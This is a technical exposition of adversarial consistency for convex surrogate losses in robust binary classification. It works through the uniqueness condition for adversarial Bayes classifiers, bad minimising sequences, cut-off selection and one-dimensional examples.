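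For the block at ε = 1/8, we can take η̂ = 3/4 for |x| ≤ 3/8 and η̂ = 1 beyond that. A +1 point with 1/4 < |x| ≤ 1/2 reaches the lower value by moving inwards by 1/8, and a −1 point can't get past |x| = 3/8. Any values between 0 and 3/4 would work equally well on |x| < 1/8, the interior of the degenerate interval D from the previous section, because no +1 point can get there and every −1 point can still reach a point outside it where η̂ = 3/4.

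Let B be the set where η̂ > 1/2. The adversary can make B misclassify a +1 point x exactly when η̂ ≤ 1/2 somewhere within ε of x. Since the attack moves x to the smallest value in reach, this happens exactly when η̂(x′) ≤ 1/2. In the same way, B loses a −1 point exactly when η̂(x′) > 1/2. Therefore

R^ε(B) = P1*(η* ≤ 1/2) + P0*(η* > 1/2) = ∫ min(η*, 1 − η*) dP*

which is the lower bound R̄(P0*, P1*). So B is optimal, and so is the attack. The argument for the set where η̂ ≥ 1/2 is the same.

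These two sets lose P0*(η* > 1/2) and P0*(η* ≥ 1/2) of class −1 respectively, which are the two bounds from before. Among optimal classifiers, they therefore lose the least and the most −1 data, though they need not be the smallest and largest as sets, because η̂ can take arbitrary values in places such as the middle of the block. If the classifier is unique up to degeneracy, the two shares must be equal, so their difference, the tied mass, is zero.

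For the two touching intervals with ε = 0.1, η̂ is 0 to the left of −0.1, 1/2 between −0.1 and 0.1, and 1 to the right of 0.1. The smallest optimal classifier is (0.1, ∞) and the largest is [−0.1, ∞). The tied mass is 0.2, which is twice the difference between the amounts of −1 data that the two classifiers misclassify under attack.

### Why "some" optimal attack, and why φ drops out

Frank's paper on uniqueness states the test as whether some optimal attack has zero tied mass. It would be wrong to require this of every optimal attack. Suppose the adversary in the block example moves the −1 data as before but moves only a third of the nearby +1 data inwards. Both classes then have density 1/5 between |x| = 1/8 and |x| = 1/4, so a tenth of the data is tied. No −1 point lands where its class is in the majority, so the lowest possible error is still 1/10 and this attack is also optimal. The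 ties arise because the adversary didn't move more of the +1 data inwards, and they don't indicate a second kind of optimal classifier.

For the exponential loss, R̄_φ differs between these attacks: it is 0.346 for the first and 0.273 for the second. For the hinge loss, it is 0.2 for both, because the minimal conditional risk 2 min(η, 1 − η) is twice the minimal error. Frank later proved that every attack that maximises R̄_φ also maximises R̄. The converse fails for the exponential loss, since the second attack maximises R̄ but not R̄_φ.

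The attack that comes with η̂ maximises R̄_φ for every loss φ at once. To see why, let α_φ(η) be the smallest output that minimises C_φ(η, ·). It never decreases as η grows, so the function α_φ(η̂(x)) has its smallest and largest values in each ball where η̂ does. The attack therefore moves every point to the worst loss in its ball, and the output there is the best one for η*. The adversarial surrogate risk of this function equals R̄_φ(P0*, P1*), so both are optimal. (For some losses α_φ can be infinite, as when η = 1 and φ is exponential, but cutting the function off at large values brings the risk as close to the minimum as we like.)

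The theorem's condition does not depend on φ because the same attack is the worst case for all the losses, and uniqueness depends only on how much of the data under that attack is tied between the two classes. Frank and Niles-Weed also interpret their results as an explanation for transfer attacks, in which perturbations designed to fool one model fool another as well.

### What a minimising sequence must do

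Let f_n be any minimising sequence of the adversarial surrogate risk, and use the attack that comes with η̂. Adding and subtracting the surrogate risk of f_n on the attacked data splits the excess into three parts:

R_φ^ε(f_n) − inf R_φ^ε = G1 + G0 + H

G1 = ∫ S_ε(φ(f_n)) dP1 − ∫ φ(f_n) dP1*

G0 = ∫ S_ε(φ(−f_n)) dP0 − ∫ φ(−f_n) dP0*

H = ∫ [C_φ(η*, f_n) − C_φ*(η*)] dP*

None of the three can be negative and the left side tends to 0, so each tends to 0 too. Frank and Niles-Weed call this approximate complementary slackness because it extends the exact conditions for minimisers to sequences that only approach the minimum.

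If H is small, f_n nearly minimises the conditional risk at most attacked points. If G1 and G0 are small, the attack moves most data points x to a point x′ where the loss is nearly the worst within ε of x.

Neither requirement is enough alone. A function on the two touching intervals can be excellent everywhere except at 0.5, where it equals −1. This doesn't affect H, because a single point has no mass under the attack. But the 10% of the data that can reach 0.5 has a worst-case loss of φ(−1), so G1 is large.

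The proof must still show that minimizing the loss also minimizes the classification error. This can fail when outputs are near zero because, as on the evenly mixed ball, they can change sign within the attacker's reach of a point while the loss barely changes. The proof therefore has to rule out such small outputs at the attacked points, except on a negligible share of the data.

How much small outputs raise the surrogate risk depends on η*. In the block example, let f be close to 0 for |x| ≤ 3/8 and very large beyond that. In the touching-intervals example, let f be close to 0 for |x| ≤ 0.1 and very large in magnitude beyond that, with the correct sign on each side. The table compares the surrogate risks these functions approach with the lowest possible values.

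| Loss | Block, minimum | Block, outputs near 0 | Touching intervals, minimum | Touching intervals, outputs near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Logistic | 0.225 | 0.277 | 0.139 | 0.139 |
| Exponential | 0.346 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

On the block, where η* is never below 3/4, outputs near zero keep the expected loss well above its minimum for all three losses, so a minimising sequence must eventually move away from zero there. Such outputs add no excess loss on the touching intervals, because the optimal attack leaves the labels exactly tied there.

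### A margin away from ties

Frank's Lemma 4 turns this observation into a general bound. For every r > 0 there are a margin α_r > 0 and a cost k_r > 0 such that

C_φ(η, α) − C_φ*(η) ≥ k_r whenever η ≥ 1/2 + r and α ≤ α_r

and φ(α_r) < φ(0). The mirror image holds for η ≤ 1/2 − r and α ≥ −α_r. So at a point where label +1 leads by a clear amount, an output has to exceed α_r to come close to the minimum. Merely being positive isn't enough. (The posted lemma has α_r in place of α in the bound, but the proof covers every α ≤ α_r, which is what we need.)

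The proof starts from the ordinary consistency of φ. Suppose 0 minimises C_φ(η, ·) for some η. If the data have this η at every point, the zero function, which predicts −1, minimises the surrogate risk, so consistency requires η ≤ 1/2. By the symmetry C_φ(η, α) = C_φ(1 − η, −α), the output 0 also minimises C_φ(1 − η, ·), so the same argument gives 1 − η ≤ 1/2, and therefore η = 1/2.

When η = 1/2 + r, the smallest minimiser must therefore be positive, since consistency excludes negative minimisers too. The loss there must be below φ(0), because otherwise the output 0 would do just as well. Since φ is continuous, we can choose α_r between 0 and this minimiser so that φ(α_r) lies strictly between the losses at the two. To see what happens for larger η, write

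C_φ(η₂, α) = C_φ(η₁, α) + (η₂ − η₁)(φ(α) − φ(−α)), with η₂ > η₁.

The added term never increases with α, so raising η cannot move the minimisers to the left. Every minimiser is therefore greater than α_r when η ≥ 1/2 + r. The excess conditional risk is continuous and positive for these η and all α ≤ α_r, and this range is compact once we include α = −∞, so the excess has a positive minimum, k_r.

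For the hinge loss, we can take α_r = 1/2 and k_r = r. For the exponential loss, we can set α_r to half the minimiser at η = 1/2 + r. With r = 0.25, this gives α_r = 0.275 and k_r = 0.033. With r = 0.01, it gives only α_r = 0.01 and k_r = 0.00005. The excess loss k_r shrinks to zero as η approaches 1/2, because the output 0 is a minimiser at η = 1/2. The non-convex losses that are consistent for every distribution still have a fixed positive excess loss at 0 when η = 1/2. Convex losses do not, so their consistency requires a data distribution with no ties under the attack.

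### Counting the errors

Suppose now that the classifier is unique up to degeneracy, so the attack has zero tied mass. Fix a small number δ > 0. The set where |η* − 1/2| < r shrinks to the set of ties as r falls to 0, so its mass shrinks to zero and we can choose r with

P*(|η* − 1/2| < r) < δ

Lemma 4 supplies α_r and k_r for this r.

Since H, G1 and G0 tend to 0, for large enough n the attacked points where the conditional risk of f_n exceeds the minimal conditional risk by k_r or more have mass less than δ, and so do the points x in each class where the worst loss in the ball exceeds the loss at x′ by φ(0) − φ(α_r) or more.

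Consider a +1 point x that the adversary can get f_n to misclassify. Somewhere within ε of x we have f_n ≤ 0, so the worst loss in the ball is at least φ(0). Except on a set of mass δ, the loss at x′ is therefore greater than φ(α_r), which means that f_n(x′) < α_r. Except on another set of mass δ, η*(x′) is at least r away from 1/2. It cannot be 1/2 + r or more, except on a third set of mass δ, because Lemma 4 would then make the output at x′ too costly. What remains are points with η*(x′) ≤ 1/2 − r. For class +1 this gives

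∫ S_ε(1_{f_n ≤ 0}) dP1 ≤ P1*(η* ≤ 1/2) + 3δ

and the mirror-image argument for class −1 gives

∫ S_ε(1_{f_n > 0}) dP0 ≤ P0*(η* ≥ 1/2) + 3δ

Adding the two, we get

R^ε(f_n) ≤ P1*(η* ≤ 1/2) + P0*(η* ≥ 1/2) + 6δ

With no ties, the first two terms add up to ∫ min(η*, 1 − η*) dP*, which, by the minimax theorem, is the lowest possible robust error. Since δ was arbitrary, R^ε(f_n) converges to that minimum, so the loss is adversarially consistent.

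For the block at ε = 1/8, no attacked data has η* within 1/4 of 1/2, so the argument works with r = 0.25 and leaves out no data. If a function's adversarial exponential risk is within 0.001 of the minimum, 0.346, then it misclassifies at most a 0.001/0.033 share of +1 data under attack, or about 0.03. Even if it misclassifies the entire −1 class, its robust error is at most about 0.13, compared with an optimum of 0.10. This bound is loose, but it holds for every function with a risk this low, however irregular.

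The limit argument doesn't assume that the data has a density. So if the attack that maximises R̄_φ has no tied mass, every loss that is consistent in the ordinary sense is also adversarially consistent. The density assumption is needed only to link uniqueness to ties.

The same counting argument also bounds the excess error when there are ties. Let t be the tied mass of the attack that comes with η̂, and choose r so that the data with 0 < |η* − 1/2| < r has mass less than δ. The bound on R^ε(f_n) still holds, but its first two terms now include the tied data of both classes as errors, while the lowest robust error includes only half of it. In the limit, the robust error of a minimising sequence can therefore exceed the lowest robust error by at most t/2. The functions on the evenly mixed ball attain this bound, since all of that data is tied (t = 1) and their robust error is 1 when 1/2 is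 possible.

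## What goes wrong when the optimal robust classifier is not unique?

If the data has a density and the adversarial Bayes classifier is not unique up to degeneracy, then every convex loss has a minimising sequence whose robust error stays a fixed distance above the optimum. Frank (2024) proved this other half of the theorem in the preprint of her paper on consistency by constructing such a sequence.

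### A boundary that can go anywhere in an interval

In an example from Frank's paper on uniqueness, the data is uniform on [−1, 1], and the probability of label +1 is 1/4 for x ≤ 0 and 3/4 for x > 0. Class −1 therefore has density 3/8 on the left half and 1/8 on the right half, and class +1 has these densities swapped. Without an adversary, the only Bayes classifier (ignoring sets with no mass) is (0, ∞), which is wrong a quarter of the time.

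Now let the adversary move each point by up to ε, and consider a half-line (y, ∞) with |y| ≤ ε. It loses the −1 data to the right of y − ε and the +1 data to the left of y + ε, which amount to

P0(x > y − ε) = 1/8 + (3/8)(ε − y)

P1(x ≤ y + ε) = 1/8 + (3/8)(ε + y)

When we add these, y cancels, and the robust error is 1/4 + 3ε/4 for every such half-line. Moving the boundary to the right reduces the error on −1 data by as much as it increases the error on +1 data. Predicting the same label everywhere gives a robust error of 1/2, so the half-lines are better only when ε < 1/3.

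At ε = 0.2 the half-lines have a robust error of 0.40, and the following attack shows that no classifier does better. The adversary moves the −1 data in [−0.4, 0] right by 0.2 and the +1 data in [0, 0.4] left by 0.2. Each lands on [−0.2, 0.2] with density 3/8, so the labels are tied there, on a total mass of 0.3. On the left, the adversary spreads the remaining −1 data from [−1, −0.4], with mass 0.225, evenly over [−1, −0.2]. It compresses the +1 data from [−1, 0], with mass 0.125, evenly into the same interval. No point moves more than 0.2. On that interval η* = 0.125/0.35 = 5/14, and the mirror image on the right gives η* = 9/14. The lowest ordinary error on the attacked data is therefore 0.15 in the middle plus 0.125 on each side, or 0.40.

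This attack also moves every point to where its true label is least likely, so we can take η̂ to be 5/14 to the left of −0.2, 1/2 on [−0.2, 0.2] and 9/14 to the right of 0.2. For a given η, the output ln(η/(1 − η)) minimises the expected logistic loss, so the function that minimises the adversarial logistic risk is −ln 1.8 ≈ −0.588 on the left, 0 in the middle and ln 1.8 on the right. Its risk is 0.7 · 0.652 + 0.3 · 0.693 ≈ 0.664.

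These ties don't show in the original data, where η is always at least 1/4 away from 1/2. Statisticians call such a gap Massart's noise condition, and it makes ordinary classification easier to learn. Frank points out that no optimal attack preserves it here, however small ε is. The example depends on the −1 data on the left being exactly as dense as the +1 data on the right. If the +1 data on the right were slightly denser, a boundary at −ε would beat all the others. In her later paper on convergence rates, Frank calls failures of consistency "rather atypical", and exact balances like this one are easy to disturb.

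### Constructing the bad sequence

For a general distribution, let A_min be the set where η̂ > 1/2 and A_max the set where η̂ ≥ 1/2. These are the optimal classifiers from the previous section that misclassify the smallest and the largest share of class −1 under attack, respectively.

If the adversarial Bayes classifier is not unique, this share differs between optimal classifiers, so A_min and A_max must lose different shares. Equivalent classifiers always lose the same share, so these two are not equivalent. By the definition of equivalence, there is then a set Ã with

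A_min ⊂ Ã ⊂ A_max

that is not optimal. Only this step uses the assumption that the data has a density.

We also need a function that minimises the surrogate risk and equals 0 on the tied region. Let α̃(η) be the smallest output that minimises the conditional risk C_φ(η, ·) when η ≠ 1/2, and let α̃(1/2) = 0. We define α̃(1/2) separately because, for losses such as the hinge, every output between −1 and 1 is a minimiser at η = 1/2, and the smallest is −1. The output 0 is always a minimiser at η = 1/2, because C_φ*(1/2) = φ(0). Since φ is consistent in the ordinary sense, the minimisers are negative for η < 1/2 and positive for η > 1/2, so α̃ is still non-decreasing. The argument that α_φ(η̂) minimises the adversarial surrogate risk therefore also works for f = α̃(η̂).

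Now define

f_n(x) = f(x) where η̂(x) ≠ 1/2,

f_n(x) = 1/n where η̂(x) = 1/2 and x is in Ã,

f_n(x) = −1/n where η̂(x) = 1/2 and x is not in Ã.

The function f_n is positive exactly on Ã, so for every n its robust error is R^ε(Ã), which is above the optimum.

To bound the surrogate risk, compare the worst losses of f and f_n within ε of a data point. If no point with η̂ = 1/2 is in reach, the two functions agree there and so do the losses. If such a point is in reach, f takes the value 0 there, so its worst loss is already at least φ(0). Replacing 0 by ±1/n can then raise the worst loss by at most φ(−1/n) − φ(0). This holds for both classes, and the data has total mass 1, so

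R_φ^ε(f_n) ≤ inf R_φ^ε + φ(−1/n) − φ(0)

The last two terms cancel in the limit because φ is continuous, and f_n is a minimising sequence. For the hinge loss, the excess is at most 1/n.

The function f can take infinite values, for example where η̂ = 1 and φ is the exponential loss. Truncating f_n at n and −n makes it finite. This changes no signs, so the robust error stays the same. It adds at most φ(n) to the surrogate risk, and φ(n) also tends to 0.

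Frank illustrates the construction with two equally weighted normal distributions of the same width. When their means are at most 2ε apart, the adversary can shift both onto the same curve halfway between them, making the two labels equally likely at every point. (The paper prints this condition on ε with the inequality reversed.) Predicting −1 everywhere is then optimal, as is predicting +1 everywhere. Consider a function equal to 1/n at a single point and −1/n elsewhere. As n grows, its surrogate risk approaches the minimum, but under attack it misclassifies all the +1 data and every −1 point within ε of that single point.

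In the uniform example at ε = 0.2, A_min is (0.2, ∞) and A_max is [−0.2, ∞), so f_n equals ±1/n on [−0.2, 0.2] and ±ln 1.8 outside. The table gives the results for three choices of the labels on [−0.2, 0.2]. The lowest possible logistic risk is 0.6642.

| Labels on [−0.2, 0.2] | Logistic risk, n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1000 | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 everywhere | 0.6645 | 0.6642 | 0.6642 | 0.40 |
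| +1 except at 0 | 0.6720 | 0.6649 | 0.6642 | 0.475 |
| +1 on the rational numbers only | 0.6795 | 0.6657 | 0.6643 | 0.55 |

If the classifier assigns label −1 to the point 0, the adversary can fool it on the +1 data between 0 and 0.2, which has mass 0.075 and was safe before. If both labels are dense in [−0.2, 0.2], the adversary can fool the classifier on all the −1 data to the right of −0.4 and all the +1 data to the left of 0.4, a mass of 0.275 from each class.

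The adversary does not need the dense labels. If we give label −1 to the single point 0.2 instead of 0, the adversary can move every +1 point between 0 and 0.4 to 0.2, and the robust error is again 0.55.

### How large the damage can be

The counting argument in the previous section showed that, in the limit, the robust error of a minimising sequence exceeds the lowest robust error by at most t/2, where t is the tied mass of the attack that comes with η̂. Frank doesn't state this bound, but it follows in one line from two inequalities that she uses in her proof only when there are no ties.

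For data with a density, some sequence always attains it. Take Ã to be A_min together with all the points with rational coordinates in the interior of the region between A_min and A_max. Under attack, this set loses as much of class −1 as A_max does and as much of class +1 as A_min does, because the rational and the irrational points are both dense in that region. Its excess robust error is therefore

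P0(A_maxᵋ) − P0(A_minᵋ) = P0*(η* = 1/2) = t/2

where the superscript ε again means the set of points within ε. So half the tied mass is exactly the worst excess that a minimising sequence can have in the limit, and it is the same for every convex loss with a negative slope at 0. The consistency theorem is the case in which this number is zero.

In the uniform example at ε = 0.2, the bound is 0.3/2 = 0.15, which is the gap between 0.40 and 0.55. For other radii below 1/3, the tied mass is 3ε/2, so the worst excess is 3ε/4.

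| ε | Lowest robust error | Worst limit of a minimising sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2575 | 0.265 |
| 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 0.3 | 0.475 | 0.70 |
| 1/3 and above | 0.50 | 1 |

Uniqueness fails at every positive radius, but this has little effect at ε = 0.01. The last row jumps because, as ε grows, η* rises toward 1/2 on the left of the middle interval and falls toward 1/2 on the right, reaching it on both sides at ε = 1/3. From then on, the adversary can make the two classes identical, so all the data is tied.

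### Continuous functions fail too

Neural networks compute only continuous functions, but this doesn't avoid the problem. Linear functions that get ever flatter already failed on the ball of evenly mixed data. All of that data lies within ε of the centre, but an oscillating function fails however widely the data is spread. Let the two classes overlap fully, so that P0 = P1, and define

f_n(x) = sin(πx₁/ε)/n

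where x₁ is the first coordinate. The sine has period 2ε, and moving x₁ by up to ε in either direction covers a full period. From every point the adversary can therefore reach both the value 1/n and the value −1/n. The surrogate risk is exactly φ(−1/n), which tends to the minimum φ(0), while the robust error is 1 for every n. These functions are smooth, and their slope is never steeper than π/(εn), so they get flatter as n grows. A penalty on steep slopes would not rule them out.

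Full overlap isn't necessary either. In the uniform example at ε = 0.2, take a continuous function that equals −ln 1.8 on the far left and rises to 0 at −0.2. It has a hump of height 1/n between −0.2 and 0 and a dip of depth 1/n between 0 and 0.2, then rises to ln 1.8. If each of the two rises has width 1/n, the logistic risk tends to 0.664. But an adversary can move every −1 point to the right of −0.4 to where the function is positive, and every +1 point to the left of 0.4 to where it is negative. The robust error is 0.55, the worst possible limit for this distribution, even though the function changes sign only three times.

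*On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error* (Li and Telgarsky, 2023) proves that restricting the search from measurable to continuous functions doesn't change the infimum of the adversarial surrogate risk either.

### Choosing a different cut-off

In all these examples, the outputs of f_n on the tied region lie within 1/n of zero, and the classifier thresholds them at zero. Li and Telgarsky instead propose predicting +1 where f(x) > t, with t chosen freely after training. They prove that a convex loss then bounds the robust error for every distribution, even when the optimal classifier is not unique.

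Their proof rewrites the surrogate risk as an average over cut-offs. For a differentiable loss that tends to 0, φ(a) is the integral of −φ′(t) over all t ≥ a. Consider a +1 point, and let a be the lowest output the adversary can reach from it. The cut-offs t ≥ a are the ones at which the adversary can get this point misclassified. Doing the same for class −1 and averaging over the data gives

R_φ^ε(f) = ∫ [−φ′(t) e₁(t) − φ′(−t) e₀(t)] dt

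where e₁(t) and e₀(t) are the shares of all data, with labels +1 and −1 respectively, that the classifier loses to attack at cut-off t. The integral runs over all real t. At t = 0 the two weights are equal, so for cut-offs near 0 the integrand is roughly |φ′(0)| times the robust error at that cut-off.

A low surrogate risk therefore forces the robust error to be nearly optimal for most cut-offs near zero. It does not constrain the error at any single cut-off, because one value of t contributes nothing to an integral. The bad sequences have excess robust error only for t between −1/n and 1/n. In the uniform example with dense labels, that window has width 2/n, the excess robust error inside it is 0.15, and the logistic loss has |φ′(0)| = 1/2. The product of these three numbers is 0.15/n, or 0.0015 at n = 100, which matches the gap in the table between 0.6657 and 0.6642.

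For the logistic loss, the bound that Li and Telgarsky prove is

inf over t of R^ε(f − t) − inf R^ε ≤ 1.22 √(R_φ^ε(f) − inf R_φ^ε)

For other losses, the constant and the power depend on how quickly C_φ*(η) falls below φ(0) as η moves away from 1/2.

The square root comes from the width of the window of cut-offs over which we integrate. Li and Telgarsky show that a minimiser of the surrogate risk has the lowest possible weighted error at every cut-off simultaneously, so the excess surrogate risk is the integral of the excess weighted errors. Suppose the robust error of f is at least δ above the optimum at every cut-off. The logistic weights at t add up to 1, and each differs from 1/2 by at most |t|/4, so the excess weighted error at t is at least δ/2 − |t|/4. Integrating this bound over the window |t| < 2δ shows that the excess logistic risk is at least δ². The excess error at the best cut-off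 is therefore at most the square root of the excess logistic risk, which improves the constant from 1.22 to 1.

In the uniform example, the function with dense labels at n = 100 has a robust error of 0.55 at cut-off 0. Any cut-off between 0.01 and 0.588 gives the classifier (0.2, ∞), and any between −0.588 and −0.01 gives [−0.2, ∞). Both have the optimal robust error of 0.40. Beyond 0.588 the classifier predicts −1 everywhere, and the error rises to 0.5. The theorem alone guarantees an error of at most about 0.447 at the best cut-off.

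No cut-off fixed in advance, such as 0.1, works for every loss. With the hinge loss, every output between −1 and 1 is a minimiser at a tie, so a minimising sequence can take the values 0.1 ± 1/n on the tied region, which makes 0.1 a bad cut-off for that sequence, although 0 is a good one. With the logistic loss, outputs on the tied region have to approach 0, so 0.1 works in this example. On other data, using 0.1 minimises a different error, in which a mistake on class −1 counts about 10% more than a mistake on class +1.

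The practical way to choose t is to measure the robust error at several cut-offs on held-out data, using an attack strong enough to find the errors. Li and Telgarsky still conclude that earlier authors were too quick to recommend abandoning convex losses. Their theorem supports this conclusion, because the trained function gives a good classifier once t is adjusted.

### What an algorithm actually produces

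Consistency concerns every minimising sequence, so it fails if even one is bad. A training algorithm produces only one sequence, which may be a good one. In the uniform example at ε = 0.2, suppose an algorithm considers only functions that never decrease. Thresholding such a function at zero always gives a half-line, the empty set or the whole line. As the surrogate risk approaches its minimum, the outputs must have the right sign almost everywhere outside [−0.2, 0.2], so the boundary ends up inside that interval or arbitrarily close to it. Every boundary in the interval is optimal, so the robust error tends to 0.40.

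The same restriction fails on the same data at ε = 0.5, when all of it is tied. The lowest logistic risk is then ln 2, which the zero function attains, and the lowest robust error is 1/2. Suppose we fit a linear function f(x) = ax + b by gradient descent on the adversarial logistic risk of the whole distribution, starting from a = 1 and b = 0. By symmetry, b stays at 0. The gradient pushes a towards 0, but as long as a is positive, the classifier is (0, ∞), whose robust error is 0.625. If the step sizes shrink to 0 slowly enough for a to converge to 0, a eventually jumps from one side of 0 to the other (unless a step lands exactly on 0). Whenever a is negative, the classifier is (−∞, 0) and the robust error is 0.875. The risk converges to its minimum, but the robust error never reaches 1/2.

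With the same loss, data and algorithm, changing only the starting value of b to 0.1 gives a different outcome. With step size 1/k at step k, the slope a ends up of order 1/k, while b shrinks no faster than about k^(−1/4). Eventually b is so much larger than a that the function has the same sign everywhere the adversary can reach, and the robust error settles at the optimal 1/2.

Li and Telgarsky also analyse the training of neural networks with one hidden layer. They assume that the algorithm can find the worst perturbation of every training point, which no known efficient method guarantees, and that it stops before the weights have moved far from their random starting values. With n training points, √n hidden units and n steps of gradient descent, the adversarial logistic risk on new data tends to the lowest value that any measurable function can reach as n grows, so these networks form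 a minimising sequence. If the data has a density and the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy, Frank's theorem implies that their robust error at cut-off 0 also tends to the optimum. Without uniqueness, Li and Telgarsky's result covers only the best cut-off, and whether the robust error of networks trained in practice stays above the optimum at cut-off 0 is an empirical question.

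## Which one-dimensional distributions and radii satisfy the condition?

Checking uniqueness requires a complete list of the optimal classifiers, which is usually short on the real line. Frank proved that for data with a density, every adversarial Bayes classifier on the line is equivalent up to degeneracy to a set with well-separated endpoints. Differentiating the robust error then shows where those endpoints can be.

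### Intervals and gaps longer than 2ε

Frank calls a set *regular* if it and its complement both consist of separate intervals longer than 2ε. The intervals may be infinitely long, and the empty set and the whole line also count as regular. Frank proves that every adversarial Bayes classifier is equivalent to a regular one.

To see why, take an optimal set A. Its boundary is degenerate, so we can assume A is open and therefore a union of disjoint open intervals. Suppose one of these intervals has length at most 2ε. Every point in it lies within ε of an endpoint, where the classifier predicts −1, so the adversary already fools the classifier on all the +1 data in the interval.

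Deleting this interval from A makes no +1 data in the other intervals newly vulnerable, because to move such a point into the deleted interval, the adversary must pass an endpoint where the classifier already predicted −1. The loss on class +1 therefore doesn't change. The deletion can't increase the loss on class −1 and, since A was optimal, it can't reduce it either. The old and new sets are nested and have the same loss on each class, so they are equivalent.

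We can delete all the short intervals in this way, then fill all the remaining short gaps by the same argument with the labels swapped. Filling a gap lengthens the intervals on either side of it, so no short intervals reappear. In the earlier example with a block of −1 data and ε between 1/8 and 1/4, this step fills any hole in the degenerate interval D and recovers the whole line.

### What must hold at an endpoint

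The boundary of a regular set on the line consists of isolated points, and we can move them one at a time. Let (a, b) be one interval of a regular optimal set, and let a′ be the left end of the next. The part of the robust error that depends on b is

∫ p0(x) dx from a − ε to b + ε, plus ∫ p1(x) dx from b − ε to a′ + ε

because the adversary can push −1 points into the interval from as far out as b + ε, and can push +1 points out of it from b − ε onwards. If we move b to the right by a small amount δ, the classifier loses about δ·p0(b + ε) more of class −1 and saves about δ·p1(b − ε) of class +1. Unless these amounts are equal, moving b one way or the other reduces the error. The same reasoning applies to a, so an optimal set satisfies

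p1(a + ε) = p0(a − ε)

p0(b + ε) = p1(b − ε)

At a minimum the second derivative cannot be negative either, which gives

p1′(a + ε) ≥ p0′(a − ε)

p0′(b + ε) ≥ p1′(b − ε)

At ε = 0, both equations become p0 = p1, the usual condition for the boundary between two labels. The equations require the densities to be continuous at the relevant points, and the inequalities require them to be differentiable. If a density jumps, an endpoint may also be at distance ε from the jump, as in the block example when ε is below 1/8.

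The derivation relies on the endpoints being at least 2ε apart. If (a, b) were shorter, the adversary could fool the classifier on all the +1 data inside it wherever b was, and the formula for the error would be wrong. García Trillos and Murray (2020) had already derived the two equations in *Adversarial Classification*, but they assumed that the optimal sets were finite unions of intervals and could justify this only for small ε. Frank's theorem on regular sets extends the equations to every radius.

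### Listing all the optimal classifiers

Frank turns these conditions into a procedure with four steps.

1. Find all the points that satisfy the conditions for a left endpoint a, and all those that satisfy the conditions for a right endpoint b.
2. Form every open regular set with endpoints from these two lists. The empty set and the whole line are always among them.
3. Work out which of these sets would be equivalent up to degeneracy if they were optimal.
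4. Compare the robust errors of the sets that are not equivalent. Those with the lowest error are optimal.

The list covers every equivalence class of optimal sets, since an optimal set exists and every optimal set has a regular equivalent whose endpoints satisfy the conditions. Earlier calculations of this kind started from a guess and then needed a matching attack to prove it optimal. Here, if the list is finite, comparing a few numbers is enough.

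For step 3, Frank proves a rule that covers many distributions. Suppose the data has a density and occupies a single interval, finite or infinite, and that η is 0 or 1 with probability zero, so almost every point could have either label. Then a degenerate set can contain only edge points of the classifier and points that the adversary cannot reach from the data, apart from the border of that region. Two candidates that disagree on an interval within the adversary's reach are therefore never equivalent. Frank also shows that when the data occupies a single interval, we need only consider endpoints more than ε inside it. Under these assumptions, uniqueness holds exactly when one candidate has a lower robust error than all the others.

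The rule can fail if either assumption is dropped. In the block example the labels are certain, and D is a degenerate interval in the middle of the data. For data that does not occupy a single interval, Frank gives an example with three blocks of width ε, separated by gaps of width ε. The left block holds 8/25 of the data with label +1 and 2/25 with label −1, the middle block holds 1/25 and 4/25, and the right block holds 2/25 and 8/25. Predicting +1 up to either the left or the right edge of the middle block gives a robust error of 9/25. Any other labelling of the middle block, with the other predictions unchanged, gives the same error, because the adversary can always fool the classifier on all the data there. The middle block is therefore degenerate even though its labels are far from certain, with each point having label +1 with probability 1/5.

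### Two normal distributions of equal width

Let each class hold half the data, with label −1 normally distributed around −1 and label +1 around 1, both with standard deviation 1.

The equation for a left endpoint requires a + ε to be as far from 1 as a − ε is from −1. Unless ε = 1, the only solution is a = 0. The second-order condition also holds there if ε < 1, because p1 is then rising at ε and p0 is falling at −ε. The equation for a right endpoint also gives b = 0, but the second-order condition fails there because p0 is falling at ε and p1 is rising at −ε, so a right endpoint at 0 would maximise the error.

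For ε < 1, this leaves the empty set, the whole line and (0, ∞). The empty set and the whole line each misclassify one entire class, for an error of 1/2. The robust error of (0, ∞) is

P0(x > −ε) + P1(x ≤ ε) = Φ(ε − 1)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This is 0.159 without an adversary, 0.309 at ε = 0.5, and reaches 0.5 at ε = 1. Below that radius (0, ∞) is the only winner, so the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy.

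When ε ≥ 1, the adversary can make the two classes identical, as in the previous section, so the empty set and the whole line are both optimal and uniqueness fails. When ε = 1, every half-line (a, ∞) is also optimal, because the two curves in the equation for a are identical and every a solves it. For general means and a common width, the same calculation shows that uniqueness holds exactly when ε is less than half the distance between the means.

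The attack gives an independent check of uniqueness. In the later paper on convergence rates, Frank shows that below the critical radius the best attack shifts each class by ε towards the other. At ε = 0.5 the attacked classes are centred at −0.5 and 0.5, and the lowest ordinary error on them is Φ(−0.5) = 0.309. The labels are tied only at the point 0, which has probability zero, as uniqueness requires.

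Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, had already found an optimal classifier for equally weighted normal distributions by pairing up points of opposite classes. However, finding one optimal classifier doesn't show that it is unique, and the consistency of convex losses depends on uniqueness. At ε = 0.99, any sequence that minimises a convex loss such as the logistic loss has robust error tending to 0.496. At ε = 1, both classes are equally likely at every attacked point, and the robust error of such a sequence can stay at 1.

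### Equal means and different widths

Now suppose both classes are centred at 0 and class −1 has the larger standard deviation, σ0 > σ1. Let λ be the share of the data with label +1. Frank also assumes that class +1 has the higher peak, λ/σ1 > (1 − λ)/σ0, so the ordinary Bayes classifier predicts +1 on an interval around 0.

Take σ1 = 1, σ0 = 2 and equal weights. After taking logarithms, the equation for a right endpoint becomes

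(b − ε)² − (b + ε)²/4 = 2 ln 2

This quadratic has two solutions. The smaller one fails the second-order condition, and the larger is

b(ε) = [5ε + √(16ε² + 24 ln 2)] / 3

By symmetry, the only possible left endpoint is −b(ε). The five candidates are the empty set, the whole line, the half-lines (−b, ∞) and (−∞, b), and the interval (−b, b).

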